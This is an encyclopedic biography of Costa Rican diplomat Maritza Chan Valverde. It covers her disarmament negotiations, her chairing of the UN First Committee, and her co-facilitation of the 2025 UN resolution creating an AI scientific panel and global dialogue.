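# Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rican diplomat and former Permanent Representative to the United Nations

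## Education and career up to 2022, from official biographies

Maritza Chan Valverde is a Costa Rican diplomat who served as her country's Permanent Representative to the United Nations in New York from August 2022 until 2026. She was the first woman to hold the post, which made her the ambassador who headed Costa Rica's mission to the UN and spoke there for its government. Herrera (2026) reported in *¿Por qué Laura Fernández nombró en embajadas a personas sin carrera diplomática?* that she lost the post after a new president, Laura Fernández, took office and decided to replace her. Chan Valverde stayed in government service and addressed an arms trade conference in Geneva in August 2026. Her speech, *Tratado de Comercio de Armas “Doceava Conferencia de Estados Parte”* (2026), lists her as head of disarmament at the foreign ministry.

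At the UN she worked mainly on disarmament and, from late 2024, also on artificial intelligence. She chaired the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee of all member states on disarmament and international security. She was also one of two co-facilitators of the talks that led to two new UN bodies on AI. Co-facilitators are ambassadors whom the President of the General Assembly appoints to lead talks among member states and draft a text they can accept.

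### Speaking for a government and presiding over a meeting

A Permanent Representative to the UN carries out instructions from the foreign ministry, which decides how the country votes, which resolutions it sponsors and what it will refuse in a negotiation. A small ministry cannot follow every UN committee closely, so its instructions may leave the details open, and a well-informed mission can influence the instructions it receives. Even so, a speech in a UN debate is the government's statement, regardless of who drafted it.

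For example, on 28 April 2026, in her last months in the post, she spoke at a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. In Chan-Valverde's *Conferencia de Examen del TPN 2026* (2026), "Costa Rica" congratulates the president of the conference, and the speech also includes a complaint that the two sides have not honoured these commitments equally. Chan Valverde may well agree with this Costa Rican policy, but the speech does not show whether she does.

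Member states elect the chair of a UN body, usually after the regional groups have agreed whose turn it is. The chair opens and closes meetings, gives delegations the floor, rules on procedure and, in negotiations, often proposes compromise wording. Under General Assembly rules, the chair of a main committee does not vote, but another member of the same delegation may vote instead. A chair who used the position to promote their own country's views would quickly lose the trust of the delegations whose agreement the meeting needs. When Chan Valverde presided over a meeting, a colleague therefore had to argue Costa Rica's case. Co-facilitators are in much the same position, since their text has to be acceptable to governments that disagree with their own.

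Chan Valverde's statements from Costa Rica's seat are good evidence of what her government wanted, while a document that member states adopted with her in the chair is evidence of what those states could accept. For example, in June 2024 she presided over a UN conference on small arms that adopted its final document by consensus, meaning that no state objected. She can take some credit for the agreement, but not necessarily for the document's contents, which had to satisfy countries with very different views on guns.

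### What the official biographies can establish

Four short official or semi-official texts cover her career before 2022. The fullest is *Ambassador Maritza Chan*, the biography on the website of Costa Rica's UN mission. The UN's press service published *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials* when she took up her post and *Maritza Chan Valverde (Costa Rica) Chair of First Committee* after her election in June 2024. The fourth is a speaker's biography from the United Nations Association of New York (UNA-NYC).

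The four texts most likely all derive from a single CV that the mission supplied, so their agreement on every post and year is weaker evidence than it seems. The second press notice repeats the first almost word for word, and UNA-NYC's version matches the mission's in nearly every sentence. All four also refer to an "Organization of the United States", a mistake that four writers are unlikely to have made independently. The UN labels both of its notices "Not an official record" and attributes their information to its Protocol and Liaison Service, which deals with the accreditation of diplomats.

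A CV like this is good enough for dates and job titles, because a foreign ministry knows where it sent its diplomats and colleagues would notice an invented posting. It is much weaker evidence of influence or of the quality of someone's work. The United Nations mission biography calls her "a leading advocate" for rules on AI and mentions her "vast connections", but the mission was describing its own head. It also introduces her as an academic and an activist without listing a university post or a campaign. The "twenty-five years of professional experience" is approximate too. Her career began in 1998 and had reached 27 years by 2025, the latest year in the text, so the mission either rounded the figure or forgot to update it.

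None of the four texts mentions where she studied, although the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials* for her predecessor, Rodrigo Alberto Carazo Zeledón, lists his two degrees from the University of Costa Rica and his doctorate from Geneva. The best lead on Chan Valverde's education is a profile on the Costa Rican foreign ministry's website. Cliffipedia's *Maritza Chan*, a copy of a volunteer-written encyclopedia article from 2025, cites that profile for a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Costa Rica and a master's degree from Georgetown University in Washington, D.C.

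Accounts agree on the two universities and the subject of the first degree. The exact name of the master's degree is less certain, because Cliffipedia has "Latin American Studies and Government" while other accounts have only Latin American studies. Cliffipedia also gives no years. Chan Valverde spent most of the 2000s in Washington, so she may have studied at Georgetown while working there, or finished before her career began.

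### From speechwriter to deputy ambassador

Chan Valverde began her career in the president's office rather than the foreign service. She was senior speechwriter to President Miguel Ángel Rodríguez throughout his term, from 1998 to 2002.

In 2002 she moved to the Costa Rican embassy in Washington, where she worked until 2005. She then joined Costa Rica's mission to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the countries of the Americas, which is also based in Washington. This was her first multilateral post, and she held it until 2009.

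Her rank in these years is uncertain. Cliffipedia lists her as a minister-counsellor, a senior grade just below ambassador, both at the OAS and in her next post in New York. It cites the United Nations Association of New York for the OAS post, but the association's biography states only that she "served" at the mission. The UN notices don't give a rank either, so it is safer to leave the title out.

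From 2010 to 2015 she worked at Costa Rica's UN mission in New York. According to the mission's biography, she was the country's lead negotiator on the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 treaty that sets rules for international transfers of conventional weapons. Eduardo Ulibarri, who had headed the mission since August 2010, gave the national statement when the General Assembly debated the treaty on 2 April 2013 (Ulibarri, 2013, *Republic of Costa Rica*). UN missions normally divide the work this way, with a specialist sitting through the negotiations and the ambassador speaking at the end, so the formal record of a debate can leave out the person who did most of the detailed work.

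Disarmament is an important subject for any Costa Rican diplomat because Costa Rica has no army. José Figueres Ferrer, who led the junta that took power after the 1948 civil war, abolished the armed forces that December, and the 1949 constitution forbids a standing army. The country has police forces, but it depends on international law and organizations such as the OAS and the UN for protection against other states. It had to turn to the OAS in December 1948, when armed opponents of the junta crossed the border from Nicaragua. Costa Rica therefore has a clear interest in limiting the weapons that reach its neighbours and criminal groups in the region.

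Costa Rican governments have made disarmament part of how they present the country abroad. When Alejandra Solano became ambassador to the OAS, she listed disarmament among the principles of Costa Rica's foreign policy, along with peace, democracy and human rights (Caribbean News Global, *New representative of Costa Rica presents credentials*). After 154 countries voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, President Laura Chinchilla called the result "a great triumph of our foreign policy" (The Costa Rica News, *Government happy with the approval of the Arms Trade Treaty*). Chan Valverde therefore specialized in a subject her government already cared about, and her speeches on disarmament follow a national position much older than her career.

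The UN's notices say that from 2015 to 2017 she was "Coordinator, Organization of the United States, in San Jose, Costa Rica". No such organization exists. The name is most likely an error for the Organization of American States (OAS), where she had already spent four years. Cliffipedia's version of the entry names the OAS.

Her employer is less clear. Cliffipedia places her in an OAS office in Costa Rica, which would make her an OAS employee, but the original wording fits at least as well with a foreign ministry job coordinating Costa Rica's dealings with the OAS. Foreign Brief's *Costa Rica appoints first female ambassador to the UN* supports the second reading by listing the ministry among the places where she had gained experience. The years in San José are the only ones on her CV that she could have spent at the ministry.

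In 2018 she became head of the political section at the embassy in Washington, a job that involves following US politics and foreign policy, maintaining contacts in the government and Congress, and reporting home. The biographies don't cover the time between this post and the previous one. They give only years for these jobs, so the gap could have been anywhere from a few days to almost two years. The same is true of her move from the OAS to New York in 2009 and 2010, and neither gap is evidence that she left the service.

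In March 2020 she returned to the UN mission in New York as Deputy Permanent Representative, the second most senior diplomat, who takes charge when the ambassador is away. This is one of the few dates that a source independent of her CV helps to confirm. Christian Guillermet Fernández was deputy in New York from 2019 to 2020 and became a deputy minister in San José in April 2020, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2023). A successor arriving in March would fit these dates.

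### The appointment of August 2022

Rodrigo Chaves became president of Costa Rica in May 2022, and that summer his government chose Chan Valverde to lead the mission. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Appoints First Woman Ambassador to the UN* reported that the government announced her appointment together with those of two other ambassadors. Ana Elena Pinto Lizano, like Chan Valverde a career diplomat, went to France and UNESCO. Pablo Heriberto Abarca Mora, a former congressman who had run the national chamber of tourism, became ambassador to Mexico. In New York, Chan Valverde succeeded Carazo, whose background was mainly in politics, business and law. He had been an ombudsman, a member of the Legislative Assembly and a company president, although he had also represented Costa Rica at the General Assembly as a special ambassador in the late 1970s.

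The government appointed Chan Valverde Permanent Representative to the United Nations with effect from 15 August 2022, and the mission's biography lists her as deputy until the day before. A new ambassador must then give the Secretary-General a letter of credentials, in which the government confirms that the ambassador may speak for it. The Tico Times noted in advance that the new ambassadors were still waiting for their letters. Chan Valverde presented hers to António Guterres on 26 August, the date that the United Nations later gave for its original notice. Cliffipedia confuses the two steps by giving 26 August as the date of appointment in its text and 15 August as her first day in office in its summary box.

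Chan Valverde was the first woman to be Costa Rica's Permanent Representative in New York, as the mission's own biography correctly states. The United Nations credentials notice instead describes her as the first Costa Rican woman "to serve as Ambassador to the United Nations" since the country signed the UN Charter in 1945. Taken literally, this is wrong, because ambassador is also a personal rank that diplomats below the head of a mission can hold. Emilia Castro de Barish, who joined the New York mission in 1957, became an ambassador in 1981 and served there until 1999. Nazareth Avendaño Incera held the same rank at the mission from 1989 to 1999. In the 2010s, Elayne Whyte Gómez headed Costa Rica's separate mission to the UN's office in Geneva.

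## Disarmament work, from treaty talks to the First Committee

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Chan Valverde joined Costa Rica's mission in New York in 2010, the year states began preparatory talks on the Arms Trade Treaty. The Tico Times' *Landmark Arms Trade Treaty spearheaded by Costa Rica's ex-President Óscar Arias* (2014) traces the idea for the treaty to Central America's civil wars in the 1980s and gives Arias, a Nobel peace laureate, the main credit. In 2006 Costa Rica and six other countries wrote the General Assembly resolution that started the UN process.

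The treaty covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. Each party must run a national system for controlling exports. It must refuse any transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or that it knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk of serious human rights violations, terrorism or organized crime, and refuse the export if that risk is overriding. These duties are legally binding, although NTI's *Arms Trade Treaty* notes that there is little verification.

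The fullest account of her part in the talks is her own essay in *Civil Society and Disarmament 2014* (2015), by Garcia, Chan and colleagues. The UN's disarmament office commissioned the collection from four national delegates. In her essay, she describes herself as Costa Rica's lead negotiator on the treaty. The essay also establishes that she was minister counsellor in New York from 2010.

Costa Rica's main goal was to bring small arms and their ammunition under the treaty because, according to the figure she cites, firearms caused 42 per cent of homicides in Latin America. Small arms became the eighth category of weapons the treaty covers. Parties must also control ammunition exports, but the treaty's rules on imports and reporting do not apply to ammunition.

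At the final conference in March 2013, she drafted a stronger text on public reporting of arms transfers with Tomoaki Ishigaki of Japan and Dovydas Spokauskas of Lithuania, and 37 states backed it. The adopted treaty requires annual reports but does not expressly require parties to publish them. Forty states supported another Costa Rican proposal, under which exporters would consider whether a sale could seriously undermine the buyer's social and economic development, but the final export criteria do not include development. Costa Rica and ten other countries had more success with a clause, now in article 18, that lets the parties give the treaty's secretariat extra duties.

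The conference needed consensus, and on 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which needed only a majority and passed it five days later. Russia, China, India and Egypt were among the 23 countries that abstained, as Viollaz (2013) reported in *UN adopts groundbreaking global treaty on weapons trade*. The treaty entered into force in December 2014. A government presentation by Costa Rica (2018) lists the country as the fifth to ratify. By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, according to Chan Valverde (2026) in *Arms Trade Treaty 12th Conference of States Parties Item 7 Universalization*.

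Her essay is good evidence of what she worked on, because she names colleagues who could have contradicted her and cites conference documents, but it cannot show how much difference she made. She claims little for herself and shares the credit with the ministry's disarmament unit in San José, the two conference presidents and a long list of campaign groups. One of those groups was the Arias Foundation, whose head, Luis Alberto Cordero, later wrote an article on the treaty with Harmon. *Breaking the Cycle* credits Costa Rica with "an integral role", but she thanks both men in her essay as partners, so they are not outside observers. In 2022, The Tico Times called her "crucial" to the negotiations but gave no example.

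According to the United Nations mission biography, the UN's regional disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean recognized her in 2014 and 2021 as one of the leading "agents for change" in the field. The biography gives no reasons for either choice.

### The working group on ammunition, 2022–2023

Her next large negotiation was about ammunition, which the Arms Trade Treaty had only partly covered. The Programme of Action, the UN's 2001 political agreement against the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons, leaves it out because some governments had always resisted including it. Ammunition can reach criminals and armed groups if it is poorly guarded, and it can explode if stored badly. In December 2021 the General Assembly set up a working group of all member states to write political commitments on managing ammunition from manufacture to disposal.

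The group elected Albrecht von Wittke of Germany as chair. It elected Chan Valverde, then deputy ambassador, as vice-chair on 23 May 2022, according to the United Nations' *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023). The Assembly had planned three working sessions but had to add a fourth, and the group met 38 times in all.

Iran wanted both the preamble and the main text to stress that the commitments were voluntary, while the European Union thought this unnecessary. Some states also resisted mentioning the Arms Trade Treaty, which many countries have not joined. Maletta and Mustafić's *The Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management* says that Russia and Belarus reportedly raised some of their objections only at the end. Russia objected to wording on gender and the lack of a categorical ban on supplying ammunition to groups not authorized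 by the recipient country's government. On 9 June 2023 the two countries dissociated themselves from the framework but did not force a vote, so the group could still adopt its report.

The framework's design made it easier to accept. It is voluntary and has 15 objectives, with 85 measures in two tiers. States commit to a common set of measures for each objective and may choose others that suit their circumstances. The measures include checking the condition of stored ammunition, limiting the quantity of explosives at one site, and requiring documents that name the final user. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted the framework with no votes against and five abstentions, from Belarus, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

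Von Wittke told the First Committee that the result would not have been possible without Chan Valverde's work "on key aspects of the Framework", according to the United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). Chairs usually thank their deputies, and he did not say which aspects. But he had watched her work for a year, so his statement is better evidence than anything her own mission wrote.

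Another diplomat, Ávila, argued Costa Rica's case in the group. Four days before the adoption, she called the draft a delicate balance that Costa Rica could support (Ávila, 2023, *Open-ended working group on conventional ammunition*). She also asked the group to keep a reference to "diversion", the movement of ammunition from legal owners to illegal ones.

### The small-arms conference of June 2024

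A year later Chan Valverde had to deal with ammunition again as president of the Fourth Review Conference of the Programme of Action. The conference had to assess how well states were carrying out the 2001 agreement and agree on measures up to 2030. A preparatory committee had recommended her for the post in February 2024 and asked her to consult governments in advance, so the conference had a draft to work from when it opened on 18 June.

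The most detailed independent account is Bjertén (2024), in *Small Arms Monitor, Vol. 12, No. 2*, a newsletter published by a women's peace organization that favours stricter controls. The ambitious first draft referred to climate change and the new ammunition framework, and mentioned gender in about 25 paragraphs. Chan Valverde handed three unresolved subjects to other missions, which held closed consultations in parallel: Indonesia on ammunition, Switzerland on international assistance, and the Philippines on a proposed group of technical experts.

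The debate over gender took longer than delegates had expected. France, Mexico, the United Kingdom and others wanted to keep the phrase "women and men in all their diversity", while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jamaica and Saudi Arabia rejected it. The phrase was dropped, as was a proposal to study masculinity and guns. The reference to climate change was reduced to one about the environment.

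By 27 June the text looked finished. The next afternoon, when Chan Valverde asked whether the conference could adopt it, the United States requested a vote on paragraph 43, which mentioned the ammunition framework. Ghana replied that if the paragraph was open again, it wanted stronger wording there and the return of two deleted paragraphs. The United States then asked for votes on those too. Egypt proposed a ten-minute break. When delegates returned an hour later, the United States and Ghana withdrew their requests, and the conference secretary read out changes to nine paragraphs on diversion. In a result Bjertén called "consensus-ish", the conference adopted the document at 17:25, with Russia distancing itself from the paragraphs on gender but not blocking adoption.

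The United Nations (2024) report on the conference records only that states adopted the document "as orally revised, by consensus". In the final wording of paragraph 43, states merely "take note" of the ammunition framework and describe it as voluntary, separate and distinct. Elsewhere they undertake to make unlicensed gun manufacture a crime, act against illicit 3D-printed weapons and prevent diversion at every stage of a weapon's life. They also promise to make reasonable efforts to report every two years. Many of these commitments are subject to national law, and none is legally binding. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs singled out the new expert group, which will examine 3D printing and the difficulty of tracing plastic and modular guns.

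In the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, António Guterres thanked all participants and "especially" Chan Valverde for months of preparation. Bjertén, who regretted much of what the text had lost, credited her with finishing on time. Chan Valverde was responsible for the preparation, the use of facilitators and the timetable. Her role in the final bargain is less clear, because Bjertén heard only rumours about the talks during the break and does not describe what Chan Valverde did in that hour.

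In August 2026, as the ministry's head of disarmament, Chan Valverde called for closer links between the Arms Trade Treaty, the Programme of Action, the ammunition framework and the UN protocol on firearms (Chan Valverde, 2026, *Arms Trade Treaty 12th Conference of States Parties Item 4 General Debate*). The document adopted under her presidency two years earlier was far from this Costa Rican position, because it kept the ammunition framework "separate and distinct".

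### Chair of the First Committee

On 6 June 2024, shortly before the small-arms conference, the First Committee elected Chan Valverde to chair its work during the General Assembly's 79th session. She was elected by acclamation (without a ballot), as is usual when there is only one candidate. She was the first woman to chair the committee while serving as a Permanent Representative. Another woman, Mona Juul of Norway, had chaired it in 2006 as a deputy permanent representative, according to the mission's biography.

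The committee meets for about five weeks each autumn. It begins with a general debate, then discusses particular subjects such as nuclear weapons or outer space, and ends by voting on draft resolutions. The full General Assembly normally acts on the approved drafts in December. Many drafts return every year with small changes, and delegations often ask for separate votes on single paragraphs so they can object to a phrase without rejecting the whole text.

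The chair of the First Committee manages time more than substance. In October 2023 Chan Valverde's predecessor, a Lithuanian ambassador, had 205 speakers left and four days to hear them. He could enforce limits of five minutes for a country and seven for a group, and he proposed shorter speaking times and extra meetings. Draft resolutions belong to the countries that sponsor them, and the chair cannot stop a delegation from demanding a vote.

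In 2024, the First Committee approved 77 drafts, including one on autonomous weapons, and took nearly 200 separate recorded votes (United Nations, *As Conflicts Rage across Regions, Cooperation Vital for Enduring Peace, Disarmament, Non-Proliferation*). On a single day it took almost 50 votes on 15 drafts (United Nations, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*). The General Assembly later adopted 72 of the committee's texts at two meetings (United Nations, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*). The other five may have been delayed because drafts that cost money usually wait until the budget committee has examined them.

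The last meeting was among the most contentious. Russia proposed two amendments to a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space, and the committee rejected both by more than 20 votes. Costa Rica abstained, and its representative explained that the amendments went beyond what the sponsors had intended. Russia then intervened seven times to delay approval of the 2025 programme of work, complaining that the United States had not issued visas to several Russian delegates. Syria, Cuba and North Korea supported the delay and four Western delegations opposed it, but the committee approved the programme.

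In her closing remarks, Chan Valverde told delegates that weapons "do not keep the world safe or deter war". She presented this as a view many delegations had expressed during the session, though governments that rely on nuclear deterrence would dispute it. Reaching Critical Will's *The First Committee concludes its work for 2024* (2024) quoted her approvingly but doubted that the 77 resolutions meant much amid so many wars and continuing nuclear modernization.

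### The nuclear conference of 2026

Chan Valverde again represented Costa Rica when the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in spring 2026. In her speech of 28 April, *2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), she called on the nuclear powers to stop expanding their arsenals and begin disarmament talks immediately. She relied on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that they must hold such negotiations and bring them "to a conclusion".

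She also urged the countries that must still ratify the nuclear test ban treaty before it can take effect to do so without delay, and all nuclear-armed states to keep refraining from tests. She said states without nuclear weapons should have an unconditional and legally binding promise that nobody will use such weapons against them. She wanted the conference to reaffirm the disarmament commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and to recognize that the ban on new nuclear powers cannot last without progress on disarmament.

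The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The last draft still called on the nuclear powers to ratify the test ban treaty and refrain from testing. But it no longer included earlier criticism of growing arsenals or stronger wording on binding security promises, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five recognized nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

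This failure helps show how much a presiding officer can achieve. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had also prepared carefully, circulating a draft early and cutting it from 13 pages to eight. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thought that this approach had brought the parties remarkably close to agreement. But the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

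Chan Valverde had faced a similar threat on the last afternoon of the small-arms conference, but the governments involved had more room to compromise. The United States could give up its votes after other delegations accepted changes on diversion, and Russia could dissociate itself from the gender paragraphs without blocking the rest. The commitments were also voluntary, which made it easier to give way. A president can lose an achievable agreement through a poor draft or bad timing, but Chan Valverde avoided both. Viet's experience suggests that the same skills would not have been enough if the United States had refused to trade concessions.

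## How artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons entered her work

Chan Valverde worked on autonomous weapons and civilian artificial intelligence, which the UN handles separately. She took up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, as a disarmament issue on which Costa Rica already had a firm position. Her work on civilian AI began in November 2024, when the president of the General Assembly asked her to help lead talks on two new UN bodies.

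### Costa Rica's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can keep treaty negotiations from starting. Costa Rica set out to build support elsewhere. On 23 and 24 February 2023, it held a regional conference near San José with FUNPADEM, a local organization. According to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, this was the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject in Latin America and the Caribbean.

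Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reported that 29 countries from the region attended and 33 joined the final statement, the Belén Communiqué. The 33 countries called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Supporters of this approach usually want to ban systems that people cannot adequately control and limit the rest. The communiqué had no roadmap, but Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* noted that Caribbean countries with no seat in the Geneva talks had joined it.

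The foreign ministry in San José made this policy. Its vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet, had told an earlier meeting that "we cannot wait any longer" for a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Chan Valverde had headed the New York mission for six months when the conference met, and her mission was responsible for pursuing the policy at the General Assembly.

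India, Russia and the United States were the most consistent opponents of treaty negotiations in Geneva. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons and that nobody has shown a need for new ones. India considers a treaty premature. The United States has preferred non-binding principles, and has argued that automated targeting could be more precise and spare civilians. All three favour the Geneva forum, where the main military powers take part and other countries cannot outvote them.

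The Harvard clinic replies that the laws of war were written for humans, not machines. That is a good argument for clearer rules, but the practical objection remains that a treaty would achieve little if the countries developing the weapons stayed out. Costa Rica had accepted a similar risk when the Arms Trade Treaty went ahead without consensus.

### The General Assembly resolutions

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. Chan Valverde chaired the First Committee in autumn 2024, when it approved a second resolution, led by Austria, by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia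 voted against.

Resolution 79/62 provided for informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, not treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* counted 96 participating states and called the consultations the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. The large majority for the resolution therefore shows that many governments were willing to discuss the subject in New York, but some of them may not want a treaty.

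Chan Valverde spoke at the opening as chair of the First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), so her speech was not Costa Rica's national statement. Costa Rica itself hosted a reception that evening with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, according to UNODA's programme (2025).

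By October 2025 another ambassador chaired the committee and Chan Valverde was speaking for Costa Rica again. In the general debate on 8 October, Chan-Valverde (2025) compared the world's 2024 military spending of $2.7 trillion with the UN's regular budget, which was less than one 750th of that. Six days later the UN issued *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a new draft resolution with Costa Rica among its 21 sponsors. When the committee discussed conventional weapons on 23 October, Chan-Valverde (2025) began with the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, and invited governments to an international conference on the problem.

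### The mandate for two AI bodies

The civilian process began with the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. In it, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which an advisory body to the Secretary-General had proposed. The compact left almost everything else undecided, including who would choose the scientists and what the dialogue would produce.

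General Assembly President Philémon Yang appointed Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, the ambassador of Spain, as co-facilitators to settle these questions. In their first letter to member states, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) wrote that Yang had announced their appointment in a letter of 8 November 2024. Some sources suggest a January date, which comes from the co-facilitators' first consultation with governments, on 17 January 2025. Spain's government issued a press release that day saying that the two ambassadors "will act" as co-facilitators (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025)).

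They held a second consultation with governments on 19 February, a day after hearing from companies, researchers and campaign groups. On 28 February they circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the ideas they had heard. It described a panel of independent experts chosen on scientific merit, with an open call for nominations and a selection committee. It did not specify who would sit on that committee, and this became the hardest question in the talks.

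### The dispute over who chooses the scientists

The first full text, or zero draft, appeared on 19 March 2025 and divided the panel into two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20 to choose the research topics and oversee all reports. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 to contribute to them, so governments would have chosen most of the panel's members but not those in charge of the content.

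Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the main division was between developing countries and richer ones. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which fund much of the research it would have to assess.

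Outside groups were also divided. Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a joint letter to the two co-facilitators, warned of corporate capture and domination by states. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving governments more power through a council of 40 member states. The council would approve the experts and the annual report, and could change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority. Scientists without current ties to government or industry would still write the draft. Morse, Trager and Lall reasoned that governments would be more likely to act on a report they had helped to approve.

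The co-facilitators' next draft, on 15 May, proposed a single panel of 40 members, chosen by an appointment committee of 20. The Secretary-General would name half of the committee, and governments would elect the other half through a new "Plenary on AI". This body, under the General Assembly, would meet twice a year and comment on the panel's work (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*).

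This lasted less than three weeks, until the second revision on 4 June removed both the committee and the plenary. The Secretary-General would instead issue an open call and recommend a closed list of 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said the draft combined governments' edits with "bridging proposals" of their own. The draft was much simpler, but at first it satisfied neither side. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a civil society analysis, called it "a clear regression" that made the appointments more dependent on states. The analysis also reported that the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, could not support the text.

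A third revision on 24 June required candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged. It also barred UN employees from serving and limited each country to two members (Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). On 17 July the co-facilitators circulated a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning the text would count as agreed if no government objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025)). A fifth revision followed on 1 August, so at least one government had probably objected.

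The fourth revision of the resolution, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), no longer asked the Secretary-General to consider governments' nominations, and it limited the number of experts from one institution but not from one country. The final text restored "due consideration" for governments' nominations and allowed no more than two experts of the same nationality or affiliation. These changes suggest that nominations and limits by nationality were still in dispute. Developing countries had pressed for a say in nominations, so the restored wording was at least a partial success for them.

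The second difference was over what the dialogue would lead to. The Group of 77 wanted a clear outcome, while Global Partners Digital warned against texts that only states would negotiate. Across successive drafts, the proposed outcome changed from a declaration to a chapter in a later review, then to a separate resolution, and then back to a declaration. The only outcome promised in the final text is "common understandings", which is vague enough to cover almost any result.

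### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution creates a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Their report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means it can describe the likely effects of a policy but not tell governments to adopt it. The panel may also issue shorter briefs, and its co-chairs can report to the General Assembly up to twice a year.

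The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, held alternately in Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and help for countries that lack computing power or skills. A different pair of co-chairs runs each meeting and writes a summary. The second pair must also consult governments on the common understandings before a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Neither body can make rules. The resolution provides no new money, so the UN must support both from existing resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public.

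Both bodies are limited to civilian AI. The Global Digital Compact already covered only non-military matters, and each draft from June onwards made the exclusion more explicit. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses. A face-recognition program, for example, may serve a police force or an army. The limit also meant that autonomous weapons stayed with the First Committee and the Geneva talks. Chan Valverde chaired that committee throughout the AI negotiations, but as co-facilitator she could not insist on adding Costa Rica's concerns about weapons to the text.

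Governments gave the co-facilitators much of the credit for the agreement. On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) thanked them for their "steady guidance", but added that its flexibility did not mean it had given up its main priorities. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the two ambassadors' leadership key to the consensus in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), but this is weaker evidence because one of them was Spain's own. The drafts show that they were willing to abandon elaborate proposals quickly when these failed to win support. But both ambassadors signed every letter, so Chan Valverde's contribution cannot be separated from Gómez's.

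### The panel and the dialogue in 2026

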